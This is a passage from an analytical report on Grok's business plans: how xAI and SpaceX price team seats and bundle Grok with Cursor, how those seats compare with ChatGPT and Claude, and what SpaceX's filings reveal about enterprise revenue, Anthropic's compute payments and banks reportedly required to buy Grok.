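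The seats do not include other companies' models, such as Claude, which programmers can also use inside Cursor. The team pays for those by the amount of text processed, from the first request. According to Cursor (2026), a standard team seat used to cost $40 a month, or $32 with annual billing. SpaceXSI points out that the new seat costs less and includes three times as much coding usage. But the old seat also had an allowance for other companies' models, so a programmer who mostly uses Claude could now cost the team more.

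The bundle saves money for a firm whose programmers are happy with Grok's models. A firm that bought a Grok Business seat and a standard Cursor seat for each of ten programmers paid $700 a month. Ten Premium seats cost $300 a month, although heavy users may need a larger allowance.

On 30 November the company renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, so a security officer who searches for that name will also find reports about the July uploads and the exposed web apps. The July tests were of the coding assistant, so they aren't evidence about the editor. A company that wants to ban only one of the three products called Grok Build needs to describe it in its policy, because the name alone doesn't identify it.

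### Single sign-on without an Enterprise contract

The team plan of The X Subscription includes SSO, which required Grok Enterprise at the launch. xAI's documentation still limits SSO to Enterprise customers, but it is dated 10 October, two days before the company announced the new subscription.

Both statements are probably correct, because they concern different products. The documentation covers Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, while teams on The X Subscription use Cursor's accounts and SSO. A firm with Grok Business seats would therefore have to sign an Enterprise contract or move to The X Subscription to get SSO.

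Directory sync still requires an Enterprise contract on both products. xAI's price page lists it next to SSO under "Team management", which could suggest that small teams get both, but Cursor offers it only with Enterprise. A company of sixty people can now require everyone to log in through its own system, but it still has to manually remove people who leave.

The change only brings Grok level with Claude on single sign-on (SSO). Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists SSO among the features of an ordinary Claude team seat.

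### Is Grok Business still on sale?

xAI probably no longer sells Grok Business to new customers, although it does not seem to have announced the plan's end. In late November, xAI's price page listed only The X Subscription, its team plan and a custom Enterprise plan. A small firm that wants Grok at $30 a seat would now buy Premium team seats.

Existing seats still work. In November the company's instructions for Grok Bot included sign-in steps for holders of a Grok Business seat, and Cursor listed the plan among those that xAI or X bills. Grok Enterprise customers have to ask their account manager about Grok Bot.

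Grok Business customers have less certainty about what they can keep in the long run. SpaceXSI promised that subscribers to SuperGrok, Cursor and X Premium could keep their current plan, price and features, but it did not mention Grok Business. The standard business licence is also called SuperGrok, so the promise may cover it, but a customer with many seats should get this confirmed and ask whether it can still add seats at the old terms. Teams on Cursor's old plans can add seats, but those plans are closed to new customers, according to Cursor's *Pricing and plans*, and existing customers keep them only until they switch or cancel, so a firm that switches may be unable to go back.

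Before switching, an administrator should check the Privacy Mode setting. xAI says that for Grok Bot it does not train on customers' data "with Privacy Mode enabled", a condition that was not in the promise at launch. Privacy Mode may be one of the "Customer-controlled user settings" mentioned in the October contract, though the contract doesn't name it. Team administrators can enforce Privacy Mode for everyone, and any firm that chose Grok because of the promise not to train should do so on the first day.

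### Prices compared with rivals

Launch reports gave different prices for ChatGPT. TechRadar listed ChatGPT Business at $30 a seat and said it was cheaper with annual billing. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok Business and Enterprise with compelling vault* listed both ChatGPT and Claude at $25. Most likely, TechRadar quoted ChatGPT's price with monthly billing and VentureBeat its price with annual billing. Grok Business therefore cost the same as ChatGPT with monthly billing.

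Grok Business now costs more than ChatGPT Business and Claude Team. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business General FAQ* lists a standard seat at $25 with monthly billing and $20 with annual billing, and standard seats on Claude Team cost the same. SpaceXSI has kept the price of Grok Business at $30 and lists no annual discount.

| Cheapest team seat, per month | At Grok's launch | Late 2026, billed monthly | Late 2026, billed annually |
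|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | $30 | $30 | No price listed |
| ChatGPT Business | $30, less with annual billing | $25 | $20 |
| Claude Team | $25, probably with annual billing | $25 | $20 |

A firm with 25 employees pays $9,000 a year for Grok. ChatGPT or Claude would cost it $7,500 with monthly billing or $6,000 with annual billing.

A customer who pays OpenAI for the year cannot easily drop seats when people leave, because OpenAI applies reductions from the next billing cycle. If the firm shrank to 15 people after three months, it would still pay $6,000 for the year, compared with $5,250 on monthly billing. Grok would cost $6,300, only slightly more than OpenAI's annual plan.

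Google's and Microsoft's prices are harder to compare because their assistants are closely tied to their office software. When the Grok plans launched, TechRadar listed Google's Gemini plans at $14 and $21 a seat. Microsoft introduced its Copilot for companies in 2023 at $30 a seat, on top of an Office subscription. These prices may have changed since. A firm that already pays for one of these suites can compare what its assistant would add to the bill with the full price of Grok, which would also come on top of the suite.

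### Why the seat price can mislead

Each seat has a usage limit, and the companies set different limits. xAI advertised high rate limits at the launch, but a $30 seat now has the lowest allowance of any paid team seat.

Until June 2026, Grok had a separate daily limit for each product, so a designer could run out of images while hardly using the chat. xAI then replaced these limits with one weekly allowance. It says a chat message uses little of the allowance, while a high-quality video or a long coding task uses far more. A lawyer who asks Grok twenty short questions a day may never reach the limit. A colleague in marketing who makes videos could reach it early in the week, which would make the same $30 worth much less to her.

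Heavier users can change which product is cheapest. If 5 of the 25 employees need a larger allowance, Grok costs $1,100 a month, or $13,200 a year, for 20 Premium and 5 Super seats. ChatGPT's larger seat costs $125 a month with monthly billing, so 20 standard and 5 larger seats cost $1,125 a month, or $13,500 a year. Grok is therefore $300 a year cheaper with this mix, although it was $1,500 more expensive when everyone had a basic seat. With annual billing, ChatGPT's larger seat costs $100 a month and its total falls to $10,800 a year, so ChatGPT is cheaper again.

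Even this comparison assumes that the five could do the same amount of work on either product, which can't be determined from the prices. Grok's users see their usage as a percentage of an allowance, and SpaceXSI describes its plans as multiples of each other. Neither measure can be converted into a number of ChatGPT messages.

The seats also include different things. ChatGPT Business includes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Grok's seats include Cursor. Claude's team seats come with credits for Anthropic's API, whereas SpaceXSI bills API use separately. In an example from Anthropic, three standard and two premium seats bring $260 of credits a month, or $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium one. The credits would cover the cost of the Claude seats for a firm whose developers would otherwise buy that much API use, but a firm without developers may have no use for them.

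The firm would learn more from a short trial than from the price lists. It could give the same ten employees, including a few of its heaviest users, each product for two weeks and record how many reach the limit and what the extra usage costs. Two weeks is the minimum because the allowance refreshes weekly and the first week will include a lot of experimenting.

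## Who bought the plans, and how much money do they bring in?

SpaceX does not report how many companies pay for Grok or how many seats they have. Its accounts still allow an estimate of the upper limit, which is low. Most of the AI revenue SpaceX now reports comes from renting computers to other companies, mainly Anthropic, which sells a rival to Grok.

SpaceX started publishing these figures when it prepared to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Its AI segment combines Grok with X's advertising, subscriptions and data sales, so the segment's revenue is much larger than Grok's.

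| Period | AI revenue | Operating result | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | Loss of $6.36 billion | Business plans on sale for the last two days of the year |
| January to March 2026 | $818 million | Loss of $2.47 billion | First full quarter of the business plans |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | Anthropic started renting computers in May |
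| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Profit of $431 million | Full payments from Anthropic, purchase of Cursor |

The figures for 2025 and early 2026 are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its share-sale prospectus. In 2025, the segment spent about three dollars for every dollar it earned.

### Is $365 million the total from subscriptions?

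Some reports understate subscription revenue. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gives $365 million as the revenue from X and Grok subscriptions in 2025, but in the prospectus that figure is the increase over 2024. Social Media Today (2026) reports the figure correctly.

SpaceX does not give total subscription revenue in its discussion of the results, but other figures in the prospectus narrow it down. Subscriptions are part of a category called "AI solutions and infrastructure", which also covers data licensing and the API. According to SpaceX, this category brought in $1,357 million in 2025, and advertising brought in the other $1,844 million. Data licensing grew by $88 million that year, so it must have brought in at least that much. Subscriptions to X and Grok therefore brought in between $365 million and $1,269 million.

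Nearly all of this came from private individuals. The figures for early 2026 are more useful for judging the business plans.

### How much could business seats have brought in?

By SpaceX's own count, paying subscribers rose from 4.9 million at the end of December to 6.3 million at the end of March. The March total comprised 4.4 million X subscribers and 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers, up from 0.9 million for SuperGrok in December. SpaceX lists SuperGrok Lite in the March figure but not in the December one, so some of the growth may come from a new type of plan.

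It is unclear whether these counts include business seats. SpaceX may have counted standard business licences with the individual SuperGrok plans, since both use that name. The prospectus calls Grok Business and Grok Enterprise "products that we believe will be attractive to enterprises and governments" but gives no seat numbers alongside them. The Innovation Attorney (2026) noted that SpaceX disclosed neither Grok's share of subscription revenue nor any API revenue.

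SpaceX separates consumers from organisations in its Starlink business, where companies and governments paid $4.2 billion in 2025, and it could presumably do the same for Grok. Companies tend to publish figures that make them look good, so the lack of a separate figure for Grok suggests that the number was small, though SpaceX may have thought that a three-month-old product did not need separate reporting.

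The growth in subscription revenue gives a firmer limit. In the first quarter of 2026, X and Grok subscriptions brought in $177 million more than a year earlier. There were no business seats in early 2025, so they should have brought in at most $177 million in early 2026, unless revenue from individuals fell. At $90 per seat per quarter, that would be just under 2 million seats.

The real number was almost certainly far lower, because individual subscriptions grew quickly at the same time. SuperGrok averaged about 1.4 million subscribers during the quarter. If each had paid $30 a month, they would have brought in $126 million. Some were already subscribers a year earlier, and some paid more or less than $30, but individual subscriptions could easily account for most of the increase.

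API revenue seems to have grown even less. In 2025, revenue from AI solutions and infrastructure rose by $465 million. Subscriptions and data licensing account for $453 million of that, which leaves $12 million for everything else, including the API. In the first quarter of 2026, the same calculation leaves $2 million. API revenue might have grown more if another source of revenue shrank or if SpaceX counts some API contracts as subscriptions, but otherwise the API was bringing in very little.

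Only a rough estimate is possible for the second quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that new computing contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in AI revenue, which leaves $960 million for advertising, subscriptions, data licensing and the API. Advertising on X averaged about $460 million a quarter in 2025. If it stayed near that level, subscriptions, data licensing and the API together brought in about $500 million.

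If 10% of this came from companies paying for Grok seats, that would be $50 million, or about 560,000 seats at the list price. The accounts don't show the actual share, but even at 25%, business seats would have brought in $125 million, less than 5% of the segment's revenue.

### Where did the $7.56 billion come from?

Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue almost tripled in the third quarter. SpaceX also renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence". Advertising brought in $538 million and solutions and infrastructure brought in $7.02 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

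SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to new computing contracts, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok. *SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓* (黄, 2026) specifies that Grok's wider use was among both companies and consumers. SpaceX did not say how much this use contributed, so it does not show how well Grok is selling to businesses.

The computing contracts are easier to measure. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres in Memphis, with lower payments in the first two months. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter.

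Anthropic seems to have paid more than that. SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. That is about $5.0 billion, or two thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic.

Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person for the identification, but Anthropic's filing makes it very plausible. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion until 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. The two companies had evidently expanded the deal since SpaceX described it in its prospectus.

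After Anthropic's payments, about $2.0 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue remains. This has to cover several things:

- computing contracts with other customers, which include Google and Reflection AI according to ICT Business
- Cursor, from the date SpaceX took it over
- subscriptions to X and Grok
- data licensing and the API

The last two items together brought in about $500 million in the second quarter, if the estimate above is right. The remaining $1.5 billion probably came mostly from Cursor and the other computing customers. To earn that much from Grok alone, xAI would have had to sell companies almost 17 million new $30 seats in three months.

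Grok's revenue may be even harder to separate out in later accounts, because The X Subscription bundles Grok with Cursor. If a firm buys ten team seats because its programmers like Cursor, SpaceX could describe the sale as growth in Grok, and outsiders couldn't tell.

### How many seats would it take?

A $30 seat brings in $90 a quarter. This makes it possible to express the segment's other income in seats:

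| Amount | Dollars per quarter | Equivalent number of $30 seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the segment's third-quarter revenue | $75.6 million | 840,000 |
| Advertising on X | $538 million | 6 million |
| Anthropic's payments as first agreed | $3.75 billion | 42 million |
| Anthropic's likely payments in the third quarter | $5.0 billion | 56 million |
| Anthropic's payments from December 2026 | $9.3 billion | 103 million |

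SpaceX would need 33,600 customers with 25 seats each, or 840,000 seats in total, to reach 1% of the segment's revenue. That is almost half the number of SuperGrok subscriptions it counted in March. Grok Enterprise may cost more per seat, which would reduce the number of seats needed.

Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's prospectus estimated the worldwide market for AI applications in companies, excluding China and Russia, at $22.7 trillion. At $30 a month, or $360 a year, that would be 63 billion seats, more than seven for every person alive. The estimate only makes sense if companies pay for AI to do a large part of their work, so it is very weak evidence of demand for an assistant at that price.

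### What if Anthropic leaves?

Under the terms in the June prospectus, either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had requested the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with the ones Anthropic published in October. There are now two agreements. Notice can be given from January 2027 for one and from March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027.

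If the segment had earned nothing from Anthropic in the third quarter and its costs had stayed the same, its profit of $431 million would have been a loss of about $4.6 billion. SpaceX could rent the computers to someone else or use them for Grok, so losing Anthropic would not necessarily cost that much. But the segment's first profit doesn't show that Grok covers its costs. If the rental income fell, SpaceX could raise Grok's prices or cut usage limits for business customers.

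Under the arrangement, SpaceX also benefits when Anthropic does well. If a company chooses Claude over Grok, Claude may still answer its questions using SpaceX's computers.

Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed the market. SpaceX wrote that the deal let it earn money from "unused compute capacity", but also said it had enough left for its own models.

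Johnson may be right, but another explanation is that SpaceX increased its computing capacity from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year, and few products could have grown fast enough to use all of that. The spare capacity shows only that Grok did not need every computer SpaceX built, not how many companies use it.

### The banks that had to buy Grok

The best-documented sales to large companies were tied to SpaceX's share sale. On 3 April 2026, the New York Times reported that Musk was requiring banks, law firms, auditors and other advisers on the sale to buy Grok subscriptions. TechSpot notes that four people familiar with the matter described the requirement. Three of them said some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars and had started integrating Grok into their IT systems.

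Reuters adds that the sums were per year. Musk and SpaceX did not respond to its questions about the report. Of the five lead banks, four declined to comment and Morgan Stanley did not immediately answer. The report therefore depends on several unnamed sources, though Reuters printed no denial.

The banks had a good reason to agree, even if their staff never used Grok. Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Wants a Piece of the SpaceX IPO Action* (2026) put the fees from the share sale at more than $500 million. The cover of the June prospectus lists 23 banks, so an equal split would have given each about $22 million, but lead banks normally receive much more than the others. A lead bank that expected to earn $80 million could spend $20 million on Grok and still come out $60 million ahead.

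These purchases could make up a noticeable part of Grok's business revenue. If five banks each paid $20 million a year, they would bring in $25 million a quarter, as much as 11,000 firms with 25 seats each. SpaceX reported subscription growth in the second quarter, just after the banks reportedly agreed to buy, but it didn't disclose how much came from them.

Some of a bank's money may also have gone to the API or to special security arrangements rather than seats. At the list price, $20 million a year would pay for about 55,000 seats, which is a lot for a product that the bank did not choose freely. MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs* reports that Musk also told the banks to advertise on X, but that spending would count as advertising revenue.

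The banks' employees may still have found good uses for Grok once they had it. Renewals would be much better evidence of this than the original purchases, because the share sale is over and the banks have less to lose by cancelling. The banks might still renew to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which will need to borrow and may buy other businesses. If SpaceX names a bank as a reference customer, a buyer should ask that bank how many employees use Grok every week and whether it would have bought Grok without the share sale.

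### Sales to governments

SpaceX sells governments a separate version of Grok called xAI Gov. In its January announcement, the Pentagon did not say how many people there use Grok or how much SpaceX earns from it.

A "Customer A", most likely the US government, provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion. According to the prospectus, this revenue came from all three of SpaceX's segments, so the customer must have bought something from the AI segment. That could have been Grok, or it could have been advertising or data from X. Rockets and satellites probably account for nearly all of the $3.9 billion.

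### Grok against its rivals

SpaceX says that 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026. That total includes people who used Grok for free, and someone who asked it to explain a joke on X counts as much as an analyst who worked with it all day, so it can't be compared with the number of employees who use ChatGPT or Claude at work.

Anthropic reportedly expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, including revenue from individual subscribers and developers as well as companies with team seats. In the same quarter, SpaceX's AI segment brought in $960 million, excluding the new computing contracts, and about half of that was probably advertising. These figures suggest that Anthropic earned about twenty times as much from its AI products as SpaceX could have earned from subscriptions, data licensing and the API together.

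The comparison predates SpaceX's takeover of Cursor, which made SpaceX a much bigger supplier of AI tools to businesses, at least to those with programmers. We don't yet know how many of those businesses will also use Grok for other work. SpaceX could answer much of that question by publishing the number of team seats and how many seat holders use Grok each week.
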